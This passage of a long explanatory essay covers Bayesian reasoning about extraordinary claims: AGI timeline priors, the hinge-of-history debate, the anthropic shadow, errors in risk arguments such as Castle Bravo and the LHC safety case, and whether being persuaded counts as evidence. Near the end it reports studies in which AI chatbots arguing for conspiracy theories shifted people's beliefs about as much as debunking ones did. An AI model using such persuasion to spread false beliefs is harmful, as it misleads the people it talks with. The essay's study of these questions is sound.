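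None of these versions uses evidence about how close researchers are to AGI or how fast they are approaching it. Davidson left this evidence out on purpose, to find out what a person should believe before considering it, and he notes that many people regard it as the most important evidence. The omission becomes awkward when one updates the yearly version. If 2021 to 2026 count as six more failures, the chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6 per cent, regardless of how much AI improved in those six years.

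Bayes' rule can account for the missing evidence. Suppose that the progress since 2021 is 20 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it will not (an invented figure). Odds of 10 to 369 then become 200 to 369, and the probability rises from 2.6 to 35 per cent. Two people who accept the same prior can therefore reach very different probabilities if they disagree about how strongly the progress supports AGI by 2036.

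### The argument from ordinariness

A forecaster without past cases can also get a prior from their own place in history. Few periods can be among the most important, so ours probably isn't. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2020) set out to test the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill calls people influential if they can do a lot of expected good by spending a given amount of resources directly. His version of the claim is that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

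He sets his prior by treating himself as a random draw from everyone who ever lives, which is called the self-sampling assumption. By the same reasoning, the prior chance that a given Scot is among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential people is one in 100 million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, the chance falls to one in a million trillion.

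Raising the higher of these prior probabilities, one in 100 million, to one in ten would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a ratio of about 3. MacAskill says that the arguments that AI or engineered viruses make this the decisive period are informal and that few outside critics had examined them in depth, so he doubts that they are millions of times stronger as evidence than a good trial.

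His second argument is that people have become more influential as they have learned more. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival, so he would have done better to pass his money on to us. If knowledge keeps growing, we should expect our successors to use money better than we can.

This second argument shows that MacAskill's question is very different from the one people usually have in mind when they ask about danger from AI. A generation that faced a great catastrophe without understanding it would not count as influential under his definition. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both arguments and finds important ambiguities in the definition.

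The tiny prior also applies only if the future is vast. If humanity died out this century, those alive now would be a sizeable share of everyone who ever lived. The prior is therefore evidence against the view that a superintelligence will soon fix the values of a civilisation lasting billions of years, but it gives no reason to think that extinction is improbable. Taken alone, the self-sampling assumption even makes early extinction more probable. Someone who gives equal odds to 200 billion and 200 trillion people ever living, and then learns that she is about the hundred-billionth, should favour the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. Philosophers call this the doomsday argument. MacAskill avoids it by also accepting the self-indication assumption, which gives more probability to worlds with more people and exactly cancels the effect.

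### Ord's prior for early times

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, objected to the prior in comments on MacAskill's earlier version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He proposed the Jeffreys prior, a relative of Laplace's rule that adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the record. After n failures, it gives the next trial a 1/(2n + 2) chance of success. If modern humans have been around for 2,500 centuries and none of those centuries was the hinge, the chance that the next one will be is about 1 in 5,000.

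That is small, but far larger than one in 100 million, and it does not depend on how many people are still to come. The reason for favouring early times is that some events can happen only once. If each century has the same chance of extinction, or of someone gaining permanent control of the future, the event is more likely to happen in the first century than in the hundredth, because it can happen in the hundredth only if the previous 99 passed without it.

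MacAskill calls the proposal a red herring. He objects that the answer depends heavily on the reference class, and that nobody would use such a prior for "funniest" or "most beautiful". He adds that anyone starting from this prior would have expected the most influential people to have lived already. On the figures above, the prior would have given a 99 per cent chance at the start that the hinge would come within the first 2,500 centuries. Davidson found the same fault in Laplace's rule, and a lower starting chance would fix it here too. MacAskill agrees that earlier people may well be more influential, but he wants to treat the reasons for this as evidence, not as part of the prior.

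### Temporal Copernicanism

In 2024, the essayist and AI sceptic Freddie deBoer brought the argument from ordinariness to a wider audience with *The Temporal Copernican Principle*. He wrote that people should assume they do not live in a particularly important time, just as astronomers assume that Earth has no special place in space. He was criticising the historian Yuval Noah Harari. If humanity lasts 300,000 years and Harari lives to 100, his life covers 0.033 per cent of human existence (deBoer mistakenly gave 0.33 per cent). He thought people should be especially suspicious of claims to live at a turning point because everyone is inclined to overrate their own time.

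One of his readers compared this to judging the safety of a flight by the accident rate for all flights after a wing has come off. The blogger Scott Alexander made a more systematic reply. Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, argued that the calculation works only for events that are equally likely in any year, such as asteroid strikes. Nuclear weapons were never going to appear in the century after 184,500 BC. The share of history that falls within one lifetime depends on what one spreads the events over:

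| Events spread evenly over | Example | Share in a lifetime today |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | The largest asteroid strike | 0.03% |
| People | The greatest playwright | 7% |
| Technical and economic progress | The most important invention | About 15% |

For the last row, Alexander measured progress proportionally, so that a doubling counts the same whenever it happens. Like Hanson, he defined a singularity as a change on the scale of farming or industry. There have been two such changes, so he doubled 15 per cent and got a prior of about 30 per cent that another would happen within a lifetime.

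Spreading inventions over progress is clearly better than spreading them over calendar years, but the 15 per cent figure is shaky. Alexander based it partly on world output, which has tripled in deBoer's lifetime, and he treated this as 20 per cent of all proportional growth. A tripling is about 1.6 doublings, so his figure implies that the world economy has only ever doubled about eight times. Hanson counted 26 doublings since the start of the hunting era, which would make deBoer's lifetime about 6 per cent of the total and the chance of another such change about 12 per cent. Either figure is hundreds of times larger than deBoer's.

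Alexander was less sure about extinction. He argued that if the world ended tomorrow, the 7 per cent of all humans who have ever lived who are alive now would have been right to expect it in their lifetimes, so their position would not be an incredible coincidence. But he said that 7 per cent is not the probability of the world ending, and that he did not know how to calculate that probability.

MacAskill had changed his mind by 2025, when he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that human-level AI might be only three to five years away. He thought so partly because he had informally compared the two ways of reasoning since 2017, and the inside view had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI, though he wished he had kept a formal score. In response to the argument from ordinariness, he said that AI investment is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen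 only once. He therefore expects unusually fast progress in the next five or ten years compared with any other decade.

deBoer did not move. deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, written the same year, called it the best bet anyone can make that tomorrow will be more or less like today. He pointed out that mass-market cars had visibly remade the United States within 25 years, and asked to see changes like that from AI before he would be impressed. This is a fair test of whether a revolution has happened, but a poor test of whether one is coming. MacAskill's example of the coronavirus shows why. In January 2020 the streets of most cities looked normal, and anyone who took the growth in infections seriously could tell that they would not stay that way.

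In 2026 deBoer offered Alexander a bet, quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, that the economy would remain basically "normal" through February 2029, judged by measures such as unemployment, output and wages. The bet would test what Alexander expects from AI specifically, but would hardly test their dispute about priors. A 30 per cent chance spread over an 80-year life is little more than 1 per cent over three years, so deBoer would almost certainly win even if Alexander's prior were right.

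### Extraordinary claims and ordinary evidence

deBoer allowed that people could live in a special time, but said that this would be an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan made that maxim famous in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*, where he applied it to reports of visitors from other planets. The idea is much older. David Hume argued in his essay on miracles (1748) that nobody should believe a report of a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the report to be false. He was comparing two improbable things, that the event happened and that the witness is mistaken or lying, and telling readers to reject the less probable one.

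Under Bayes' rule, a claim with very low prior odds needs evidence with a very high likelihood ratio to become probable. The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is correct if "extraordinary evidence" means that. It misleads people who take it to mean dramatic or hard-to-obtain evidence, because even dull evidence can have an enormous likelihood ratio. Richard Price, the minister who had published Thomas Bayes's work, made this point against Hume in 1767, observing that any particular lottery result is extremely improbable, yet people rightly believe a newspaper's report of it.

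A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible results. Suppose a newspaper misprints the result once in every 1,000 draws. If the numbers it printed were really drawn, the chance of its printing them was 999 in 1,000. If other numbers were drawn, the paper must have made a mistake and also happened to print these six out of 14 million possibilities. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 14 billion, which turns prior odds of 1 to 14 million into posterior odds of 999 to 1, so this report is as reliable as the paper's lottery results usually are.

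Now suppose that a friend says he has won the jackpot. The prior odds are again 1 to 14 million. But people who misread their tickets, play a joke or run a fraud all say that they have won, rather than picking a story at random from 14 million. If one loser in 100,000 says so, the likelihood ratio is at most 100,000, and the odds are still about 140 to 1 that he has not won. A call to the lottery office could settle the matter, since the office is unlikely to make the same mistake or take part in a joke.

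MacAskill draws the same distinction with playing cards. A shuffled pack dealt face up produces a sequence with a prior probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet people believe what they see. If the cards come out in perfect order, they should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. He calls such claims "fishy", and thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is one of them, because poor reasoning would often lead people to it. People notice current events more than the distant past or future, and campaigners against extinction have a motive to exaggerate. The Chinese statesman Li Si made a similar claim more than 2,000 years ago, when he told the ruler of Qin that his chance to unite the country was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

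MacAskill's comparison with a randomised trial makes the task look harder than it is, because ordinary facts provide much of the evidence needed. If a trillion trillion people are to come, the prior chance of being among the first hundred billion or so is about one in ten trillion, yet a history book is enough to establish that we are among them. Living so early matters, as he accepts, because humanity is still small and on one planet, where a single group can affect everyone.

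He considers fast growth the strongest argument on the other side. Growth of 2 per cent a year cannot last, because after 10,000 years there would be 10^19 economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. He says that anyone who thinks it at least 10 per cent likely that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should therefore think it at least 10 per cent likely that it falls within the present 10,000 years or so. Spread evenly, that gives each century a probability of 1 in 1,000, even higher than the figure from Ord's prior. Raising 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 requires a likelihood ratio of about 110, whereas MacAskill had asked for a ratio of 10 million. An argument about AI could provide a ratio of 110 if people would seldom find it convincing when it was wrong.

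### Records that only survivors can keep

Humanity's long survival is weaker evidence that extinction is improbable than it seems, because any civilisation that looks at its past will find that it has never died out, however dangerous its world is. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. They argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk from disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, because nobody survives the worst ones to record them.

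Suppose a planet is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a dangerous planet has a 50 per cent chance of losing its inhabitants each century. The chance that a dangerous planet's inhabitants last ten centuries is 1 in 1,024. An ordinary use of Bayes' rule therefore gives inhabitants who have lasted that long odds of 1,024 to 1 that their planet is safe. According to the survivorship argument, however, anyone alive to look is certain to find a record free of extinction on either kind of planet, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds remain even.

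Critics think this throws away good evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. He would not be there to wonder about it if they had hit him, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss, because his survival was much more probable if they did mean to. In the same way, if the universe has equal numbers of safe and dangerous planets, nearly everyone who sees a tenth century lives on a safe one.

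The critics seem right about that case. Survivorship does mislead someone who studies a group that has lost its failures, such as an investor who calculates average returns using only the funds still trading. The question is harder in a huge universe where all planets are equally safe or all are equally dangerous, and nobody knows which, because some planet would have survivors with a clean record either way. People who accept the self-indication assumption still conclude that the planets are probably safe, because safe planets would have more observers, but philosophers who reject it can reach other answers.

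One way around the problem is to look at extinctions that people could observe. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated from humanity's 200,000 years of survival that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. At that rate, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving so long. They found that the limit was consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals, which humans could still be around to record. They concluded that survivorship bias was unlikely to have distorted the limit much.

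That limit covers only natural causes, and for newer dangers the record is too short to show much, even without a survivorship effect. By 2026 the world had gone 81 years without a nuclear war. The chance of such a run is 44 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 in 100, and 92 per cent if it is 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio between the two is only about 2, so the 81 years are weak evidence about which is nearer the truth.

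## Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong

The limit of 1 in 14,000 a year on the risk of natural extinction holds only if the calculation contains no serious mistake. The same condition applies to every calculated risk, but it matters most when the risk is tiny, because the chance of a mistake can then be thousands of times larger than the risk. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) proposed a way to account for both the calculated risk and the chance of a mistake.

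Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. An expert who calculates that a catastrophe is very improbable has estimated P(X given A), its probability if the argument is sound. The probability that people actually want is:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose an argument implies that a disaster has a 1 in a billion chance of happening. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening.

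| | Chance of this case | Chance of disaster in this case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument sound | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |
| Argument flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |

The total is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the expert's figure, and 99.99 per cent of it comes from the possible flaw. If the expert refined the calculation and got 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

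Ord and colleagues use a milder example, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and get a total risk of just over one in a million. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and people should take the expert's one in a billion at face value, the 10 per cent chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

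The correction hardly matters for moderate risks. If an argument gives a 10 per cent chance of disaster, allowing for a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed cannot raise the estimate by as much as a tenth of a percentage point.

### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. For an asteroid that may hit Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model applies the theory to this asteroid, using measured positions and masses and a decision about which other planets to include. The calculation works out the path. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose:

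P(A) = P(theory) × P(model given theory) × P(calculation)

In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because it left out radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew was heating the Earth. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

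Nobody has good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use error rates from science and medicine instead. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but the rate estimated with a statistical model was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff got the dose wrong in 1 to 2 per cent of the cases studied, even though such errors can be fatal. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

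These figures make it hard to believe that an argument has only a one in a billion chance of being flawed. They are less useful for choosing between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, because rounding errors seldom reverse a paper's conclusion and retraction counts miss serious flaws that nobody noticed.

Their main example of a bad model is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers' best guess for the yield was 6 megatons (equal to 6 million tons of TNT), with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15. Only 40 per cent of the lithium in its fuel was lithium-6, as Brookings' *Castle Bravo* notes. The designers assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which fed the fusion reaction. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the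 fallout covered 7,000 square miles. The fallout irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

The true yield was nearly double the designers' maximum because their model left out a reaction. Their range allowed for uncertainty about the numbers they put into the model, but not for the chance that the model was incomplete.

### Igniting the atmosphere

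The physicists who built the first atomic bomb considered whether it could set the atmosphere on fire. The explosion might make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and if that released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread around the world. By the time of the Trinity test in July 1945, they had concluded that this was impossible. Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether it would happen, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. But when the flash lasted longer than James Conant, one of the project's leaders, had expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire.

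Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument in a secret Los Alamos report in 1946. The fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The main loss comes from electrons, which take up energy from the hot nuclei and give it off as radiation that escapes through the transparent air. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that the nuclei react practically whenever they meet. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin became narrow at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could heat enough air to reach them. Another process would also drain still more energy from such a large volume of air.

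This method protected them from the kind of mistake that others at the laboratory made eight years later, when the Castle Bravo designers treated a reaction they knew little about as negligible. The 1946 report assigned such a reaction almost the highest rate it could have, so an error in that rate could only have led them to overestimate the danger.

A worst-case assumption doesn't protect against a process that nobody has thought of. The three physicists admitted this, writing that the air might conceivably burn in some less simple way, and that more work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller had told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

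In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, asked what it would take to start such a fire. They found that it would require a 20-million-megaton bomb and oceans with 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as ours. By then, hundreds of nuclear tests had also taken place without starting one. Little of the risk that P(not-A) stood for in 1945 remains, but the people at Trinity had none of this evidence.

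### The safety of the Large Hadron Collider

Some people also feared that particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how scientists' answer to this fear changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction near Geneva, might make one if space has extra dimensions. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, replied in a 2003 report that such black holes would evaporate almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. The next year William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, questioned whether they would evaporate.

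A second argument relied on cosmic rays, which hit the Earth with more energy than the LHC can produce. In CERN's next safety report, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that nature had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight through the planet, whereas one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. The 2008 report therefore combined several arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

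1. Microscopic black holes should decay at once, through Hawking radiation or by turning back into the kinds of particles that made them.
2. If they don't decay, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, and both are still here.
3. If they are stable and neutral, they would either grow so slowly that the Earth would survive for billions of years, or grow fast enough to have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

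If the first of these arguments fails, the second becomes stronger. Black holes would lose their charge by a process much like Hawking radiation, so physics that prevented the radiation would probably leave them charged as well.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think it settled the matter. The destruction of the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so if society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the whole safety case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then P(X given not-A), the probability of disaster if it is flawed, must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

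An earlier argument for a collider's safety had already proved flawed. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up in the United States, physicists calculated that it had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of making a dangerous strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into strange matter. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw. In 2005, after the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety argument ignored survivorship bias. Their corrected limit, under one in a trillion per year, was lower than the original.

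Johnson is more suspicious of the reviewers. Four of the five physicists on the 2008 panel worked in CERN's theory division. In an earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he noted that CERN had presented the 2003 panel as independent but never did so for this one. One member, John Ellis, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion" because the cosmic-ray argument always settled them. Someone with a sound argument might well say the same, so the remark is weak evidence of bias.

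Johnson also recounts that one of the LHC's magnet units burst in a test in 2007 because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, a mistake that four engineering reviews also missed. If each review had an independent 90 per cent chance of catching such a mistake, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 times. The reviewers more likely shared an assumption, in which case a fifth similar reviewer would not have helped much.

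The LHC has since run for years without harming anyone. This is strong evidence against a large risk, but hardly any evidence against a risk of 1 in 100,000.

### Confident predictions of doom

The same correction weakens arguments that a disaster is nearly certain. To use invented numbers, suppose one person has an argument that AI has a 99.9999 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and another has an argument that the chance is one in a million. Suppose each argument has a 70 per cent chance of being sound, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the argument is unsound. The first person should then put the chance of catastrophe at 73 per cent, and the second at 3 per cent. Neither can justify near-certainty, however conclusive their argument looks to them.

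Most published estimates are less extreme. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) stresses that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", though they come from experts' qualitative judgement. A small chance of error makes little difference to a moderate estimate, but the chance of error is hardly small when the argument concerns machines that nobody has built. If an argument gives a risk of 50 per cent, has an even chance of being sound and leaves a 5 per cent risk if it fails, the total risk is 27.5 per cent. Nearly all the LHC risk came from the case where the argument was wrong, but here most of the risk comes from the case where it is right, so a critic has to challenge P(A).

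In 2015 Scott Alexander used this reasoning against readers who put the chance of human-level AI this century at one in a million or less. He cited experiments in which people who claimed a one in a million chance of being wrong about true-or-false questions were wrong about 5 per cent of the time. He also pointed out that people who give such a low estimate are ruling out routes to AI they may never have considered. If there is a 1 per cent chance that people will engineer far cleverer humans, and a 1 per cent chance that those humans will then build the AI, the chance of AI by this route alone is 1 in 10,000.

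### What to believe if the argument fails

P(X given not-A) is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be for the LHC. Any reason for choosing a particular value is another argument, which may also be flawed.

Alexander had suggested an answer in 2010, when he distinguished the confidence inside an argument from the confidence outside it. Suppose an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and nobody knows anything else about the race. Alexander argued that any doubt about the model should move people towards 50 per cent, even if a bug is as likely to have made the figure too low as too high, because without the model they would go back to their prior of about 50 per cent.

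On this view, P(X given not-A) is the probability a person gave the event before hearing the argument. An argument with a 99 per cent chance of being sound can therefore reduce that probability by a factor of at most 100. Some of Alexander's readers had used cosmic rays to put the risk from the LHC at around 1 in 10^25. He thought this figure might be right if their argument was sound, but was far too confident once the chance of a flaw in the argument was included.

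Alexander made an exception for lotteries. A given ticket's chance of winning is tiny before anyone makes an argument, and a mistake about how the lottery works is no more likely to favour that ticket than any other. For AI or a new kind of collider, people disagree about both the prior probability and how to set it.

Going back to the prior also ignores how the argument failed. One of Alexander's readers noted that the speculative physics that allows the LHC to make black holes also predicts that they evaporate. If that physics is entirely wrong, ordinary gravity is much too weak for the LHC to make any. A disaster requires the theory to be right about how black holes form and wrong about how they disappear. This is a good reason to put P(X given not-A) well below what a vague fear of the unknown would suggest, and the election example offers nothing as specific.

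Another worry is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it when there is no plausible mechanism, so the two risks cancel out. People had proposed a way the LHC could destroy the world, although a far-fetched one.

The most direct objection to this kind of doubt predates Alexander's essay. In *Advancing Certainty*, a Less Wrong post, komponisto argued that people need reasons for thinking a model wrong, just as they need reasons for any other belief, and that past scientific errors aren't reason enough. Komponisto considered Kelvin's failure weaker evidence against today's physics because people now know what he missed and can avoid missing it again. Alexander answered that Kelvin may also have known his predecessors' mistakes and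 planned not to repeat them.

The history of the colliders provides the kind of reasons komponisto wanted. Within about six years, physicists found serious gaps in the 1999 assurance about black holes, CERN's reliance on Hawking radiation, and the strangelet calculation. This is specific evidence that a single safety argument in this field has much more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. None of the three gaps hid a real danger, which suggests that P(X given not-A) is low, but three cases are too few to establish how low. Laplace's rule would still give a 1 in 5 chance that the next gap hides a danger.

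## What being persuaded is evidence of

A physicist can look for flaws in a safety argument by checking its theory, model and calculation. Most people who hear an extraordinary claim can't do that, and have little evidence except that they found the argument convincing. How much this should count in the claim's favor depends on how often they are also convinced by arguments for false claims.

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his website Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski imagines people in robes and beads knocking at a woman's door to announce that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and that humanity must prepare. She questions them for an hour, finds no hole in their case, and ends up more convinced than she has ever been of anything. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. All her experience suggests that they belong to a cult, but they have a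 brilliant argument for ignoring that suspicion too.

Cegłowski thought people hearing the argument that superintelligence is dangerous were in a similar position, because many of its believers are extremely clever and "can argue you into the ground". The visitors' robes are evidence about the visitors, but he also had evidence about himself. In his twenties he used to drive home through Vermont forests at night, listening to a radio host interview conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned from this that he was very easy to persuade.

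### Epistemic learned helplessness

Cegłowski took the general lesson from Scott Alexander's essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young, Alexander read a book by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and thought Venus had once been a comet. The book seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, they seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the replies to them, and this went on for several more rounds.

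Alexander escaped by reading other cranks. They explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each explanation seemed practically proven, but they could not all be true. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would side with the professors of archaeology. If someone now brings him a good argument that historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind. Psychologists call giving up after repeated failure "learned helplessness", and Alexander had given up on judging such arguments.

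He called this the correct Bayesian response, and a calculation with Bayes' rule shows why. The listener's evidence is that an argument convinced her. Suppose she gives a claim a prior probability of 0.1 per cent, and that arguments of this kind convince her 90 per cent of the time when they are right and 30 per cent of the time when they are wrong. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so odds of 1 to 999 become 3 to 999. The probability rises to only about 0.3 per cent, so she should still think the claim is almost certainly false, even if she feels certain it is true.

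Alexander's four flood theories allow a rough estimate of his own likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a true theory convinces him divided by the chance that a false one does. At most one of the four is true, so at least three false theories convinced him, and none failed to. Laplace's rule then gives the next false theory at least a 4 in 5 chance of convincing him. Even if true theories always convince him, the ratio is at most 1.25.

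| Listener | Convinced if the claim is true | Convinced if it is false | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 0.1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman in the example | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.3% |
| Alexander on ancient history | At most 100% | About 80% | At most 1.25 | At most 0.125% |
| A specialist (invented figures) | 80% | 2% | 40 | About 4% |

Someone who is easily persuaded learns more from arguments that fail to convince her than from those that do. In the first row, she would fail to be convinced 10 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 70 per cent of the time if it were false, so an unconvincing case should cut her odds that the claim is true to a seventh of what they were. Persuasion is also weaker evidence when the speaker is gifted, because most true claims would have convinced her anyway, so the speaker's skill mainly makes her more likely to accept false ones.

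Recent experiments with AI chatbots give some idea of the ratio for ordinary people. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), chatbots that argued for conspiracy theories changed people's beliefs about as much, on average, as chatbots that argued against them, though very large changes of mind were more common when the chatbot was debunking a theory. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true claims had an advantage, but only in conversation and only among people already confident of their view. The advantage was smaller when the persuader was an AI, possibly because humans find it hard to argue well for something they think is false. These results suggest that the ratio is often close to 1, although a small shift in belief after a chat is different from a conversion.

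### Arguments that survive selection

The ratio falls further if other people have chosen which arguments a listener hears. If a typical argument for a true claim convinces her half the time, and a typical argument for a false claim convinces her 5 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio for an argument picked at random is 10. But advocates drop the arguments that fail and repeat the ones that work. If they can try 20 independent arguments, the chance that at least one would convince her is almost 100 per cent for a true claim and 64 per cent for a false one. The ratio drops to about 1.6, even though nobody has lied and she judges each argument as well as before.

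*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell on how listeners also select themselves. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and those who find it weak leave. The rest raise objections, hear a second round, and the process repeats. Suppose 1,000 people start, the claim is false, and each of five rounds satisfies 70 per cent of those who hear it. Only 240 people hear the fifth round, and 168 of them end up as believers. The believers can then say that most people who engaged with the whole case accept it, and that most people who considered any particular sceptic's objection found the answer satisfactory. Both statements are true, yet only 17 per cent of the people who started were persuaded.

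If each of five rounds of argument satisfied 90 per cent of its listeners when the claim was true and 70 per cent when it was false, and only satisfied listeners went on to the next round, then 90 per cent of those who heard the last round would believe a true claim and 70 per cent would believe a false one. The share of believers among people who finished is therefore weak evidence of whether the claim is true. Their share among everyone who started is stronger evidence, because it would be 59 per cent for a true claim and 17 per cent for a false one, but people who leave early seldom write down why.

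Some forecasters who doubt the highest estimates of AI risk think that a small, clever community spent years producing arguments for the danger, while people who found the idea absurd worked on other things. They compare this to Christian apologetics, where far more people work full-time on defending the faith than on refuting it, so the defenders usually seem to win the debate. They concede that defenders of evolution once had a similar advantage over creationists and were right. An imbalance of effort makes the quality of the surviving arguments less informative, but it isn't evidence that the conclusion is false.

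People who are more worried reply that arguments for AI's safety are also selected, because researchers who build AI far outnumber those who warn about it and have every incentive to argue that it is safe. They also say that after decades of public dispute, anyone can look up the main arguments on both sides. One reader of Noosphere89's post had at first distrusted the case for AI risk because he thought clever people could have talked him into it. Over four years he read critics' replies and became more convinced, because the critics did not seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 accepted this as evidence, but thought arguments could provide only limited evidence because selection was so strong and hard to remove.

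Hearing both sides helps, though the order and number of arguments can still decide the result. When AI Impacts ran a casual survey of Americans on arguments for AI risk, adding counterarguments reversed their effect. A reader suggested adding a response to each counterargument, and wondered if that would reverse the effect again, as Alexander had found with Velikovsky.

### Kripke's paradox

Alexander refuses to let certain arguments move him. The philosopher Saul Kripke had found a puzzle about such refusals by 1972, when he lectured on it in Cambridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with a parked car:

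1. A driver knows that her car is in the car park.
2. If it is there, any evidence that it is somewhere else is misleading.
3. She should disregard evidence that she knows is misleading.
4. So if a reliable colleague reports seeing a car just like hers towed away, she should disregard him.

Each step looks sound, but the conclusion is absurd. Gilbert Harman, who published the puzzle in 1973, answered that once she has heard her colleague's report, she no longer knows that the car is there, so she no longer knows that the report is misleading. Kripke replied that she could still decide beforehand, while she does know, to avoid her colleague. But he didn't think such a policy was always wrong. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes his later remark that "sometimes the dogmatic strategy is a rational one".

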